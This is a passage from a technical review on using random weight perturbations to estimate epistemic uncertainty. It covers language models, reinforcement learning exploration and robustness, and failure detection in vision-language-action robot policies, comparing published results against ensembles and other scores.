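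The baselines don't include an ensemble or ordinary answer sampling. Semantic entropy normally compares the meanings of several sampled answers, but here the model checked the same answer several times, and the score measured how much the checks varied.

### Perturbed models with different skills

All these methods treat disagreement between noisy copies as a sign that the model has not learned something. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this. Gan and Isola added equal Gaussian noise to the weights of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights and measured how often a noisy copy did better than the original on a given task. Such copies were rare for small models but became steadily more common as model size increased.

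The improved copies were mostly specialists. Gan and Isola ranked 500 noisy copies on each of seven tasks in mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry. They then computed

discordance = 1 − average correlation between the rankings on two tasks

This is 0 if the same copies do best at everything and 1 if the rankings are unrelated. It rose with model size. Chance could also produce unrelated rankings, if the copies differed so little that luck on the test questions decided their order. But some of the differences between copies must be real, because selecting copies on training questions improved results on new ones. The 50 best of 5,000 copies of Qwen2.5-3B, voting together, answered 87.1 per cent of GSM8K questions correctly, compared with 79.8 for the original. A good part of this gain came from voting, since the single best copy scored substantially lower.

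A model can have specialists nearby in weight space even when its training loss is flat. Suppose the training data contain two tasks in equal amounts, and moving the weights by δ changes the loss by gδ on one and −gδ on the other, so the average loss stays the same. If TFB's 500 examples contained both tasks equally, the rule would allow unlimited noise, and each noisy copy would get better at one task and worse at the other. If the examples came from only one task, the noise would raise the loss averaged over copies once its effects were no longer exactly linear. The amount of noise and the uncertainty estimate therefore depend on which tasks the examples cover. Gan and Isola likewise conclude that a flat pretraining loss can hide sharp differences between tasks.

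Some of the variety reflects formatting rather than knowledge. Gan and Isola compared the answers of a group of 50 selected copies with those of the original Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K. On 12.3 per cent of the questions, the group got the right number where the original had been wrong. On another 19.0 per cent, the original already had the right number but wrote it in a format the checker rejected. Liu and colleagues count badly formatted answers as invalid, so noise that disturbs the format could raise their score on a question the model can solve.

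Even the newly solved questions are hard to classify. If two weight settings fit the training data equally well but give different answers, their disagreement is epistemic by definition. But a small random change to the weights adds no facts about arithmetic, so a copy that solves more problems must be making better use of what the original had learned. Such an error might be fixable without more training data. One could check by training the model further on the kinds of question its noisy copies disagree about. Disagreement caused by missing data should shrink with more examples, while disagreement about format might remain if the new examples had the same mix of formats.

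## Reinforcement learning agents: weight noise for exploration, robustness and warning

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. The agent observes a state, acts and receives a reward, and training makes the actions that led to a high total reward more likely. The policy collects its own training data, so what it can learn depends on which states it has visited. Researchers have used weight noise to make such policies explore, and have trained policies whose reward barely changes when their weights change. They have also looked for a signal that warns when a policy reaches an unfamiliar state, mostly using related methods such as dropout and ensembles.

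### Noise that makes an agent explore

An agent that always takes the action that looks best may never discover a better one. The usual remedy is to randomise the actions. An ε-greedy agent, for example, takes a random action with probability ε at each step. These random choices are independent, so they rarely produce a sustained change in behaviour.

In *Parameter Space Noise for Exploration*, Plappert, Houthooft and colleagues (2017) instead add Gaussian noise of the same scale to every weight. They draw the noise once per episode, so within an episode the perturbed policy takes the same action whenever it returns to the same state. They tested this on a row of states where the agent starts near the left end, with a reward of 0.001 at the left end and 1 at the right end. Random steps almost never reach the right end of a long row, but a single change to the weights can make the policy go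 right in every state. Weight noise solved the task where random actions failed, and it did better than a network with 20 separate output heads, which works like a small ensemble. They add that weight noise would probably help less if the best action differed from state to state.

The noise strength adjusts itself during training. Let d be the typical change in the action that the noise causes, measured over a sample of past states, and let δ be a chosen target. The rule is

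σ ← 1.01σ if d ≤ δ, and σ ← σ/1.01 otherwise

For a policy with one continuous action, this keeps σ² times the average squared gradient close to δ². To first order, the variance of the action in state s is then

δ² · ‖J(s)‖² / average of ‖J(sᵢ)‖²

This has the same form as the score from TFB, which also sets the noise by its average effect. The sample of past states contains mostly states the agent visits often, and the rule keeps the action moving by about δ in those states no matter how often the agent visits them. If the movement shrank with experience, the rule would increase σ to restore it.

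For Atari video games, δ does fall over time, but on a fixed schedule. Plappert and colleagues set it to match the ε-greedy agent they compare with, whose ε drops from 1 to 0.1 over the first million steps. In a game with four actions, this lowers δ from 1.39 to 0.08 in every state, whether or not the agent has visited it.

One version of the method does use the visited states to shape the noise. For TRPO, a training algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy, Plappert and colleagues multiply the noise by the inverse of the policy's curvature matrix. In the two-weight regression with a flat prior, this would make the variance at (0, 1) 10,000 times as large as at (1, 0). The correct ratio is 100, so the method would rank the two inputs correctly but greatly overstate the difference. The method also scales the noise to keep the average change in the policy within a fixed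 limit, so the overall size of the noise doesn't shrink as data accumulate.

Weight noise worked well on some tasks where rewards are rare. In two of the simulated control tasks, swinging up a pole and driving a car up a hill, it was the only kind of noise that led to a successful policy with one of the training algorithms. The Atari results are more mixed. Plappert and colleagues conclude from scores during training that weight noise often beats random actions (ε-greedy). In their table of final scores with exploration switched off, weight noise did better than ε-greedy on 8 of the 21 games, worse on 11 and the same on 2.

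### NoisyNet and learned noise

Fortunato, Azar and colleagues (2017), in *Noisy Networks for Exploration*, let training choose the noise. In their method, NoisyNet, each weight in the final layers is

w = μ + σε

where ε is random, and gradient descent adjusts both μ and σ to reduce the usual training loss, averaged over the noise. They tested it on 57 Atari games with three kinds of agent, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 100. The median score rose from 83 to 123 for DQN, which learns to predict the future reward of each action. It rose from 132 to 172 for an improved version of DQN and from 80 to 94 for A3C, which learns a policy directly.

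Learned noise could in principle shrink where the agent has a lot of experience. In the two-weight regression, with half the mean squared error as the loss, the noise increases the average loss by

½ (σ₁² · 100/101 + σ₂² · 1/101)

Gradient descent therefore reduces σ₁ a hundred times as fast as σ₂. By the time σ₂ has halved, σ₁ has halved a hundred times, so the output at the rarer input (0, 1) has the larger variance, as it should. If no training point depended on w₂, σ₂ would stay at its starting value.

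But the size of the noise depends on how long training lasts rather than on the amount of data. Repeated training on the same 101 points eventually reduces both σ₁ and σ₂ to zero, although the Bayesian variance at (0, 1) remains 0.5. The ranking is informative only if training stops before then.

In real networks the noise doesn't always shrink. Fortunato and colleagues tracked its average size in DQN agents on five games. It fell in the last layer in all five, but in the second-to-last layer it fell in two games and rose in three. They did not measure whether the noise was lower in states the agent had visited often. They also point out that their noise distribution need not approach a posterior, and that some of the improvement in scores might come from easier optimisation rather than better exploration.

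### Policies that tolerate changes to their weights

A robust policy should keep working when its actions or surroundings differ slightly from those in training. *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Yoon, 2025) connects this robustness to flatness, the property at issue in the flat-minima debate. Here, flatness means that the expected total reward hardly falls when the weights change.

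*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) restates their main result in slightly modified form, assuming that the policy's random variation has a fixed size and that small weight changes can produce any small change in the action. In the simplest case, a single action in a single state, changing the action by an amount a takes a weight change of at least |a|/‖J‖. So if the reward stays nearly the same for every weight change up to size r, it also stays nearly the same for action changes up to about ‖J‖r.

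For a given r, a larger gradient therefore gives a stronger guarantee, so a flat reward is not the same as low output sensitivity. Suppose the reward falls by ½ka² when the action is off by a. Equal weight noise then lowers the expected reward by about

½ k σ² ‖J‖²

This can be small because the action hardly changes, or because k is small and the action hardly affects the reward. On a wide, empty road, weight noise could change a driving policy's steering a lot while barely changing its reward.

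Lee and Yoon report that policies with flatter rewards were consistently more robust in simulations with changed actions, environment dynamics and reward functions. The title of the press release from their university, UNIST, overstates this evidence: *AI Reinforcement Learning Breakthrough for Accurate Decision Making in Unknown Situations*. A policy can keep earning rewards in a changed environment because its usual actions still work there, without learning anything about the change. This robustness is useful for control, but it doesn't help find the states where those actions will fail.

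Researchers can also train networks directly to tolerate weight noise. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues, 2026) does this with image classifiers, with analog chips in mind. These chips could run networks with less energy than digital ones, but they store weights as physical conductances, which contain random errors. The researchers added noise to the weights during training on CIFAR-100, then measured accuracy with new noise. The noise was proportional to the largest weight in each filter, so making all the weights larger couldn't reduce its effect.

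The table shows accuracy in per cent for four strengths of training noise.

| Training noise | No test noise | Test noise 0.03 | Test noise 0.05 | Test noise 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.31 | 71.95 | 56.21 | 47.09 |
| 0.03 | 78.96 | 75.82 | 67.97 | 52.57 |
| 0.05 | 78.69 | 76.26 | 70.43 | 56.55 |
| 0.08 | 77.05 | 75.15 | 70.96 | 61.36 |

Training with noise of strength 0.08 raised accuracy under the strongest test noise by 14 percentage points. All the networks learned from the same images, and the one most tolerant of noise was slightly less accurate without it, so its greater stability can't be due to more knowledge about the images. For every level of test noise tried, the best training noise was stronger.

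### Why a quiet signal can mislead

This is a serious difficulty for weight noise as a measure of ignorance, because training can make a network less sensitive without giving it any new information. Jacobson and colleagues measured accuracy and not the sensitivity of single outputs, but a model with three weights shows what can happen at an unfamiliar input:

f(x) = v(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)

Suppose every training point is at (1, 0), the labels average 1, and w₂ starts at zero and stays there. Any v and w₁ whose product is 1 fit the data. Training with weak noise also favours a low ‖J‖² at (1, 0), which leads to v = w₁ = 1. Compare this with an ordinary network that ended up with v = 10 and w₁ = 0.1:

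ordinary training: ‖J‖² = 100.01 at (1, 0) and 100 at (0, 1)

training with noise: ‖J‖² = 2 at (1, 0) and 1 at (0, 1)

Both networks compute the same function, and neither has any data about x₂, yet noise training reduced the sensitivity at the unfamiliar input by a factor of 100. The unfamiliar input (0, 1) now has half the sensitivity of the familiar input (1, 0), so even an alarm triggered by high sensitivity relative to familiar inputs would treat the unfamiliar one as safer.

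Noise training won't always have this effect. If familiar and unfamiliar inputs rely on separate weights, the training might reduce sensitivity only on familiar inputs and make the contrast clearer. The outcome depends on the network, so anyone who uses weight noise as a warning would have to test it again after changing the training method.

Some common training choices also affect flatness as a side effect. Many reinforcement learning methods add an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied. *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites earlier work in which this bonus smoothed the loss landscape. Two agents that visited the same states could therefore respond differently to weight noise because their entropy bonuses differed in size.

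### Warning signals in PPO agents

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm, trains a policy together with a value function, which predicts future reward. PPO learns only from data collected by the latest version of the policy. Bykovets, Metz and colleagues (2022) argue in *How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization* that this narrows the range of states the network treats as familiar, since it may forget states that only earlier versions visited.

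They compared four ways of getting several predictions for each state:

- Monte Carlo dropout, with four random selections of units.
- Dropconnect, which sets random weights to zero instead of switching off units.
- An ensemble of four networks.
- Masksembles, which uses four fixed masks that each remove some units. A setting controls how much the masks overlap.

The uncertainty score was the standard deviation of four predictions of either the policy's outputs or the value. Dropconnect is the closest of these methods to weight noise because it changes the weights at random. The study did not test Gaussian noise on the weights.

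The agents learned four simulated movement tasks, such as running and swimming, and four Atari games. For the movement tasks, Bykovets and colleagues created unfamiliar states by changing gravity, friction or the body's dimensions. For the games, they used recordings of people playing advanced levels the agents had never reached. The table gives the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar states from disagreement in the policy's outputs.

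| Task | Masksembles | Dropout | Dropconnect | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Ant | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Walker2d | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.98 |
| Swimmer | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Seaquest | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Berzerk | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Space Invaders | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.47 |

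Masksembles was the most consistent. Dropconnect was below chance on three of the four movement tasks, so unfamiliar states in those tasks tended to cause less disagreement than familiar ones. On the Atari games, the entropy of the policy's own action probabilities was no better than guessing, with a best AUROC of 0.53.

Bykovets and colleagues attribute the ensemble's AUROC of 0.98 on Walker2d to a collapsed policy, which produced almost no variety in its familiar states and so made other states easy to tell apart. The methods also changed how well the agents learned. On Ant, the ordinary agent's reward was 5,190, compared with 4,885 for Masksembles, 2,471 for dropout, 1,611 for dropconnect and 989 for the ensemble. These AUROCs therefore compare policies of very different quality. A test of weight noise could avoid this problem by using the same trained policy throughout.

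The ensemble probably learned badly because its members shared their experience. Each had to learn from states that the others' policies had reached, but PPO relies on a policy's own latest data. When the members were trained separately on Swimmer, they earned an average reward of 171 individually, but averaging their actions reduced the reward to 0.4, apparently because they had learned incompatible ways of swimming. Independently trained reinforcement learning policies can therefore disagree in familiar states because several ways of acting work well. The AUROC of their disagreement was between 0.36 and 0.67 across four tasks.

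### What a good uncertainty estimate should do

A useful estimate of epistemic uncertainty should do more than react to strange states. Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, set out four requirements:

1. Epistemic uncertainty should fall as the agent trains longer in the same environment.
2. An agent that explores by sampling from its epistemic uncertainty should learn from fewer steps than one that samples from its aleatoric uncertainty.
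3. Epistemic uncertainty should be higher in environments very different from the training one.
4. Sampling from epistemic uncertainty should also give better results in changed environments.

Plappert and colleagues' adaptive noise fails the first requirement by design, because it is scaled to keep the average change in the action at a target. Noise with a fixed σ can fail it too, as the two-weight regression showed.

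Charpentier and colleagues tested DQN agents on three small control tasks. They used dropout, ensembles and two methods that estimate uncertainty without sampling weights, but did not test weight noise. One of the two, deep kernel learning, puts a Gaussian process on top of the network's features. The other, PostNet, estimates how densely the training data cover the feature space around a state, and treats that density as a count of relevant examples.

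Only PostNet's epistemic uncertainty fell during training. To test the third requirement, the researchers replaced the states with random noise. PostNet and deep kernel learning detected these states very well, while dropout and ensembles did poorly. Agents using dropout or ensembles still learned faster when they sampled from their epistemic rather than aleatoric uncertainty. As with parameter-space noise, good exploration does not show that a method can recognise unfamiliar states.

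Random noise is also easy to detect by measuring distance from the training data. A state that looks ordinary but calls for a different action is much harder to detect.

### A policy that is confident and wrong

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) studied such a case in CoinRun, a game in which the agent earns a reward by reaching a coin. During training the coin is always at the far right of the level. When the researchers move it elsewhere, the agent often jumps over the coin and keeps running right. The agent has learned a goal that matched the intended one only in training, which is called goal misgeneralisation.

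They let the agent ask for help from a second agent trained with coins in random places. Whenever an uncertainty score crossed a threshold, the second agent chose the next action. They tried seven scores on 1,000 levels:

- Five used the policy's output: the highest action probability, the probability of the chosen action, the raw scores behind each of these, and the entropy.
- Two used an anomaly detector called Deep SVDD, applied either to the image or to the policy's internal features.

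None of them involved weight noise, dropout or an ensemble.

The agent did better when it used any of the scores to decide when to ask for help than when it never asked. But with the scores based on the policy's output, it asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it reached the coin. Asking at random moments worked better than any of these five scores and about as well as the anomaly detector, probably because the help came earlier in the level.

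To find out what a better signal could achieve, Trinh and colleagues trained two systems on the test levels to decide when to request help. The one given the image requested help 11.4 per cent of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The one given only the policy's features did so 6.1 per cent of the time when the coin was visible and 13.4 per cent when it wasn't. It had learned to request help near ledges, where coins were often placed. The researchers conclude that the policy's features do not seem to represent the coin at all.

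If they are right, noise on the last layer could not detect a misplaced coin, because the gradient there depends only on the features. "Go right" and "go to the coin" earned the same reward in training, so a full posterior would include both policies. But adding small noise to a policy that goes right may not produce one that goes to the coin, and every member of an ensemble might learn to go right. Noise on the early layers could respond to the coin's pixels, but it might respond just as strongly to a new background that is irrelevant to the task.

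## Robot policies: detecting failure by perturbing the weights

Robot policies are the most direct test of weight noise so far, because every run ends in a success or failure that an experimenter can compare with the score. Lee and Har, who ran the black-cup experiment, first tried their method on 6,000 simulated runs.

### How the method scores a movement

Most of the tests use π0.5, a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence. In simulation, it turns each observation into a chunk of ten actions. Each action has seven numbers, which control the gripper's movement, rotation and whether it opens or closes. The robot carries out the whole chunk before the policy processes a new observation.

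π0.5 generates a chunk by flow matching. It starts from random numbers and changes them in small steps until they form a sequence of actions. At each step the network outputs a velocity, which gives the direction and speed of the change. Different starting numbers can lead to different actions for the same observation, such as gripping a cup by the rim or around the middle.

For a weight matrix W₀ with d columns, a noisy copy of the policy uses

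W = W₀ + (σ/√d) · ABᵀ

A and B have 64 columns each, filled with independent Gaussian noise of variance 1. For a matrix of 2,048 by 2,048 weights, A and B together contain about 262,000 random numbers, whereas separate noise on every weight would require 4.2 million. Lee and Har perturb one matrix in every layer except the first, in the part of the network that processes images and text. They leave the part that generates actions unchanged. Each copy keeps the same noise for a whole run, so it behaves like a consistent alternative policy.

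Low-rank noise in language models followed directions taken from the trained weights. Here the directions are random, and the covariance is easy to work out. The entries of ABᵀ are uncorrelated, and each has a variance of 64, so within a matrix

Σ = (64σ²/d) · I

To first order, this is equivalent to adding equal noise to every perturbed weight, so the low rank saves memory but adds no information about the training data.

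The method compares five versions of the policy (the original and four noisy copies), all starting from the same random numbers. With different random numbers, one copy might grip the rim and another the middle by chance, and the score would include aleatoric uncertainty. *LM-X* (2026), which describes another flow-based policy, similarly notes that the spread over random starts does not distinguish several valid ways of acting from unpredictable control.

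The score is the variance of each action value across the five versions, averaged over all 70 values in the chunk. For example, suppose that the five versions give these values for one sideways movement:

0.10, 0.11, 0.09, 0.10, 0.10: variance 0.00004

0.10, 0.30, −0.05, 0.22, 0.03: variance 0.016

The original policy outputs 0.10 in both cases, so its action alone does not distinguish them. The variance is 400 times as large in the second case. The robot still carries out the original policy's action, because the copies are used only to compute the score.

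Fixing the random start does not isolate epistemic uncertainty completely. Suppose a policy goes left (−1) when its starting number z is below some boundary and right (+1) when z is above it. The boundary is at 0, and weight noise shifts it by about 0.1 either way. All the copies go left about half the time, so they nearly agree about the range of good actions. Yet the variance of their actions is zero when z is fixed at 1, because they all go right, and close to 1 when z is fixed at 0, because about half go left. Averaging over several starting numbers would make the score depend less on which one was drawn, but it would take more computation.

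### From scores to an alarm

Lee and Har average the last five scores, so that a sustained rise counts for more than a single jump. If one chunk has a score of 0.016 and the four before it each have 0.00004, the average is only 0.0032. A run's overall score is the highest of these averages.

To set the alarm threshold, they use split conformal prediction. They take 50 successful runs under familiar conditions, sort their overall scores and pick the one at position

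⌈(50 + 1) × 0.95⌉ = 49

This is the second-highest score. If a new successful run under the same conditions is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, its chance of setting off a false alarm is at most 2/51, or about 4 per cent. This limit may not hold if the conditions change, and the method never guarantees to detect any particular share of failures.

Taking the highest score in a run also tends to give longer runs higher scores. Failed runs often last until the time limit, while successful runs end as soon as the task is complete. Suppose that a failed run has 35 scores, a successful run has 20, and every score is an independent random number from the same distribution. The highest of the 55 scores is then in the failed run with probability 35/55, so a meaningless score would have an AUROC of 0.64. This affects every method Lee and Har compare. It matters less for ranking the methods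 than for judging how far any of them is above chance.

### The simulated runs

The simulated tasks come from LIBERO, a collection of household tasks with written instructions. A variant called LIBERO-PRO moves the objects, changes their appearance or changes the surroundings. Applying each kind of change to four groups of tasks gives twelve suites, and Lee and Har ran the policy 500 times on each.

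They compared weight noise with four other scores:

- Action sampling leaves the weights alone, generates five chunks from different random starts and computes the same variance.
- Action entropy uses the same five chunks. It divides space into small cells and measures how evenly the gripper's predicted positions are spread over them.
- Random network distillation trains a small network to imitate a fixed random one, using π0.5's internal features from successful familiar runs. The score is the error of the imitation, which tends to be larger for unfamiliar features.
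- PCA-KMeans groups features from successful familiar runs into clusters and measures the distance to the nearest cluster centre.

The table gives the average AUROC for each kind of change, then the AUROC and balanced accuracy over all twelve suites. Balanced accuracy averages the share of failures that set off the alarm and the share of successes that did not.

| Method | Moved objects | New surroundings | Altered objects | All: AUROC | All: balanced accuracy |
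|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA-KMeans | 0.596 | 0.689 | 0.589 | 0.625 | 0.568 |
| Random network distillation | 0.723 | 0.766 | 0.718 | 0.736 | 0.630 |
| Action sampling | 0.774 | 0.786 | 0.883 | 0.814 | 0.712 |
| Action entropy | 0.765 | 0.874 | 0.889 | 0.843 | 0.706 |
| Weight noise | 0.836 | 0.843 | 0.919 | 0.866 | 0.760 |

The comparison with action sampling is the most informative because both methods use five chunks and the same formula. Weight noise had the higher AUROC on all twelve suites, so changing the weights provides information about failure that changing the random start does not.

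Weight noise's lead over action entropy is much less secure. Action entropy had the higher AUROC on 6 of the 12 suites, including all three with long tasks. About three-quarters of the average difference comes from one suite with moved objects, where action entropy scored 0.428 and weight noise 0.640. Without that suite, action entropy averages 0.880 and weight noise 0.886. Some of the other results depend on very few failures. One suite had only 11, because the policy succeeded in 97.8 per cent of runs.

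In one failure the method detected, the policy picked up a bowl correctly but put it down where the plate had been during training. On average, the alarm came 56 per cent of the way through a failed run, compared with 49 per cent for action sampling, though these averages cover different sets of suites. Using one noisy copy instead of four lowered the average AUROC only slightly, from 0.866 to 0.852.

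### The black cup

On the real robot, weight noise came second to random network distillation. The detection time is the average percentage of a failed run that had passed when the alarm went off.

| Method | AUROC | Balanced accuracy | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action entropy | 0.716 | 0.725 | 33 |
| Action sampling | 0.803 | 0.800 | 48 |
| PCA-KMeans | 0.822 | 0.733 | 51 |
| Weight noise | 0.862 | 0.825 | 51 |
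| Random network distillation | 0.948 | 0.908 | 60 |

With 20 failures and 30 successes, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.86 is about 0.06, so weight noise's advantage over action sampling could easily be due to chance.

Lee and Har suggest that unfamiliar features may be more closely correlated with failure when the robot has only one task. But the cup was black in all 50 runs, so its colour alone cannot explain why random network distillation separated failures from successes so well. The method may have detected the results of mistakes, such as an arm in a position that never occurred in a successful run. Its alarms came later than those of any other method, which fits this explanation.

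The same doubt applies to weight noise. A failing robot soon reaches states the demonstrations did not cover, so the score may rise because of a mistake instead of predicting one. Lee and Har show individual runs in which the alarm came before the final failure, but they report detection times as fractions of the whole run, so readers cannot tell how long before or after the first wrong movement the alarm came.

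### Choosing the strength of the noise

The best noise strength differed greatly between policies. On familiar LIBERO tasks, it was 0.6 for π0.5 (AUROC 0.892) and 0.05 for OpenVLA-OFT (AUROC 0.958). OpenVLA-OFT outputs actions directly, without a random start, and Lee and Har perturbed its vision encoder.

They had to choose again for the real robot, even though it also ran π0.5, fine-tuned on the cup demonstrations. They tested five values on 30 runs with the familiar green cup, using one noisy copy:

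| σ | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.720 | 0.750 | 0.740 | 0.655 | 0.400 |

At σ = 0.3, half the best value in simulation, failures tended to have lower scores than successes. Using the simulation setting on the robot might therefore have made the alarm worse than guessing.

Weight size may explain part of the difference between networks. A layer with large weights needs a larger σ for the same relative change, so the same σ can perturb one network more strongly than another.

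The first-order formula doesn't help choose σ, because σ does not change the ranking when the noise is small. The real-robot results are roughly constant up to 0.15 and then drop sharply, so the formula has probably stopped applying by 0.2. In simulation, Lee and Har describe π0.5's AUROC as stable only between 0.5 and 0.6. If weaker noise did worse, the best results came from noise too strong for the approximation, and the equal-noise argument can't fully explain what the score was measuring.

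Choosing σ also required labelled failures. The 30 green-cup runs included 10, and the LIBERO runs used for the simulation setting also included some. Lee and Har object to detectors trained on labelled failures because collecting them can be costly and unsafe. Their method needs no training and uses far fewer failures, but the robot still has to fail a few times before σ can be chosen. Ten failures are also too few to choose σ precisely. They form 200 pairs with the 20 successes, so the difference between 0.750 and 0.740 is only two pairs.

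### Comparing separately fine-tuned policies

Lee and Har did not test Monte Carlo dropout or an ensemble, which they consider too computationally demanding for such large models. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, show that a small ensemble is computationally practical. They fine-tune one pretrained policy twice on the same data, in a different random order each time. The two resulting policies are less independent than the members of a full deep ensemble because they share their pretraining.

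Their score, velocity-field disagreement, compares the velocities that the two policies give at the same intermediate stage of generating an action. Let s run from 0, where the chunk is pure noise, to 1, where the actions are finished. They prove that, under regularity conditions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies' action distributions is

KL(p₁ ‖ p₂) = ∫₀¹ s/(1 − s) · E‖u₁(x_s) − u₂(x_s)‖² ds

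where u₁ and u₂ are the exact velocities for the two distributions and x_s is a partly generated chunk from the first policy. In a simple case one can check this by hand. If both distributions are Gaussians with variance 1 and means Δ apart, the velocities differ by Δ(1 − s)/(s² + (1 − s)²), and the integral comes to Δ²/2, which is the standard result.

In practice they use the networks' velocities and replace the integral with a sum over ten steps. The weight s/(1 − s) rises from 0 at the first step to 9 at the last, so disagreement about nearly finished actions counts most. With several policies, the average over pairs is approximately an upper bound on the epistemic part of the entropy.

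Because the divergence compares whole distributions, it largely avoids the problem with the fixed random start. In the left-or-right example, moving the boundary from 0 to 0.1 changes the chance of going right from 50 to 46 per cent. The divergence between those two distributions is only about 0.003, whereas a variance computed from one fixed start could be close to 1.

Römer and colleagues tested failure detection on a simulated pushing task, altered LIBERO tasks and a real robot arm. Disagreement between two policies had the highest average balanced accuracy, at 0.72. The next best method, which measures how unusual the policy's internal features are, reached 0.64. Disagreement raised no alarm in 81 per cent of successful runs, compared with 58 per cent for the next best method and 54 per cent for random network distillation. The last two methods, both based on features, therefore gave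 many false alarms when something was new but harmless. In the black-cup test, by contrast, random network distillation did best.

They also used disagreement to decide which new demonstrations to collect. After 150 new demonstrations on the real robot, the average success rate was 47 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for the best alternative. This comes closer to testing epistemic uncertainty, because it checks whether more data help where disagreement is high.

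### A noisy copy in place of the second policy

Römer and colleagues also ran the comparison that Lee and Har left out. They replaced the second policy with a noisy copy of the first and scored the same 152 real-robot runs, of which 85 had succeeded. The policy was SmolVLA, which has 550 million weights, and the runs included unfamiliar objects in the background. The table's middle columns give the number of stages at which the score compares velocities and the number of chunks it averages over. The original policy takes 170 milliseconds to produce a chunk.

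| Method | Stages | Chunks | Balanced accuracy | Added time per chunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four policies | 4 | 8 | 0.78 | 251 ms |
| Two policies | 4 | 8 | 0.73 | 89 ms |
| Two policies | 1 | 8 | 0.72 | 49 ms |
| Two policies | 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 32 ms |
| One policy and a noisy copy | 1 | 1 | 0.68 | 29 ms |

With the same settings, the noisy copy scored 0.02 lower than a second trained policy. This difference could easily be due to chance, since the standard error of each score is about 0.04 with 67 failures and 85 successes. Two other methods that need no extra training, action entropy and a check on whether successive plans agree, scored 0.14 to 0.25 lower than the noisy copy.

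Using a noisy copy avoids training a second policy but saves hardly any running time, because the copy also has to process the images again. When Römer and colleagues perturbed only the part that generates actions, they could reuse the image processing, but balanced accuracy was at most 0.62.

Unlike Lee and Har's noise, this noise has a standard deviation of σ times the spread of the values in each weight matrix, so multiplying a matrix by ten also multiplies the noise by ten. This removes the effect of rescaling between layers, but not between single units. Balanced accuracy was between 0.66 and 0.68 when σ was 0.1 to 0.2 in the part that processes images and text and 0.05 to 0.2 in the part that generates actions. It fell below 0.46 when σ was 0.5 in the first part, so strong noise again made the alarm worse than guessing.

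This result may be slightly too favourable to weight noise. Römer and colleagues tried eight noise strengths for each of the two parts and do not mention using separate runs to choose the best combination. They also drew the noise only once, so another draw might do better or worse. On the other hand, they used only one noisy copy. Three might do better, since ensembles gained most from going from two policies to four, but they did not try this.

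A last-layer Laplace approximation was a poor substitute for a second policy. Fitting it took about 5 hours for each version of SmolVLA, compared with 30 minutes to fine-tune a second policy for one round. Its score also tracked success rates much less closely.

### Failures and missing demonstrations

All these results measure failure, which is only indirect evidence of ignorance. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence for ensembles in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*. They repeated part of Römer and colleagues' study using ten long LIBERO tasks. The policy began with demonstrations for only three of the tasks. They computed each score from the first observation, before the robot moved.

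Disagreement between two policies predicted which tasks the robot would fail at, with a rank correlation of 0.75, but counting the demonstrations for each task gave a correlation of 0.82. Keller and colleagues conclude that a score does well on this test mainly by reflecting how much data each task has. This weakens the test as a measure of failure detection, but the result supports the claim that disagreement tracks missing data.

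At first, action entropy also ranked tasks by their lack of demonstrations, with a correlation of 0.64, apparently because the policy's actions happened to vary more on tasks it had never seen. After ten rounds of adding random demonstrations, when every task had some, this correlation fell to 0.21, while the correlation for disagreement between policies was still 0.82. Two scores that both predict failure can therefore differ greatly in how well they track the amount of data.

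Within a single task, disagreement predicted failure barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.55. About 44 per cent of the variation in outcomes was between repeated runs from the same starting situation, which also limited the best possible result. When Keller and colleagues created larger differences by rewording instructions or blacking out a camera, the AUROC rose to 0.75.

Their own method needs only one policy. It stores the policy's internal features from the demonstrations and gives a high score to observations whose features are far from all of them, much as GAPA does for activations. In the test with altered inputs, the better of two versions had an AUROC of 0.79 for failure. The other version, which takes less compute, reached 0.76 and scored 500 starting situations in 0.8 minutes, compared with 38.8 minutes for disagreement between two policies. A method for large robot policies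 therefore has to be judged against low-compute measures of distance from the training data as well as against ensembles.

Unfamiliar conditions also varied in how much they increased failures in these tests. Of the changes that the better version detected almost perfectly, some lowered the success rate by less than 20 percentage points and others made every run fail.

### What a fair comparison would need

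The headline results of the two main studies don't show whether weight noise is as good as an ensemble, because Lee and Har's balanced accuracy of 0.760 and Römer and colleagues' 0.72 come from different policies, tasks, thresholds and formulas. The test with the noisy copy is much better, but it covers only one policy, one noise draw and one noisy copy.

A fuller test would apply both methods to the same runs of the same policy, using as many noisy copies as separately trained policies and the same formula for disagreement. It would repeat the training and the noise draws several times, and compare scores at the same point in each run so that longer runs gained no advantage. Testing dropout as well would show whether the kind of perturbation matters.

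The experimenters would also have to choose σ without using the test runs. If the method is meant to work without labelled failures, they would need a rule based on familiar data alone, such as TFB's limit on how much the noise may change the average loss. An ensemble has no such setting, but the comparison should include the compute needed to train it. Keller and colleagues needed about four GPU-hours to prepare a second SmolVLA policy, plus about 35 minutes for each round of new demonstrations, and a larger policy would take far longer.

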